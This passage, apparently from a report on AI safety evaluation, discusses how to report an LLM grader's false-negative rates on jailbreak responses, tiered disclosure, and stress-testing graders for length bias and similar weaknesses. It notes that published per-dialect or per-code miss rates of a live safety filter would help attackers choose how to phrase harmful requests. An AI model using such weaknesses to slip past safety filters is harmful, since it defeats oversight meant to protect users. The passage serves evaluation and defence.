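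Some calibration sets contain material that nobody should publish, such as working instructions for a weapon. This is a good reason to withhold the responses, but not the counts. A report can state that the grader missed 20 of 60 biological jailbreaks, which gives the false-negative rate without revealing what the responses said. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to leave out sensitive details if they share them with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. For a grader, the most useful statement would come from someone who had relabelled a random sample of the responses and could confirm the counts.

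Detailed error rates can occasionally be sensitive too. If the grader also serves as a filter in the live product, a table showing that it misses half of the harmful answers in one dialect or code would help an attacker choose how to write. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. The public report could then give the overall sensitivity and specificity and the rates by model, while the developer and a safety institute receive the rates for particular dialects or codes. This exception is narrow. A grader that only scores finished tests doesn't block attackers, so publishing its weaknesses carries much less risk.

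### Stress-testing the grader

A small calibration set may contain too few informal, fictional or very long responses to estimate the grader's error rates on them reliably. Evaluators can use artificial tests to look for weaknesses in the grader. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides software for this, which RAND released free under an open-source licence in February 2026.

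The evaluator gives the software a grader, which consists of a language model and its rubric. The software then generates and runs a configurable set of tests in situations where ambiguity or nuance in the text might mislead the grader. Known problems with such graders include sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and a preference for long answers and for their own writing. Dev and colleagues cite recent studies in which a simple grader with a rubric did as well as or better than more complex methods, and they conclude that evaluators need reliable graders more than elaborate ones.

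Suppose an evaluator stress-tests a grader by making safe answers longer without changing their meaning. If the grader then flags three more in every 100, a model that usually writes long answers will have a reported rate about three percentage points higher than an equally safe model that doesn't. The evaluator could publish that figure beside the error rates for each kind of text, or change the rubric and rerun the test.

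Such tests take little effort, so an evaluator can repeat them whenever the grader's version changes. They can't replace the human-labelled sample, because the correction needs the grader's error rates on responses that the model actually gave. Error rates on the test items may differ from these, since the evaluator chooses how many of the items are long, informal or ambiguous.
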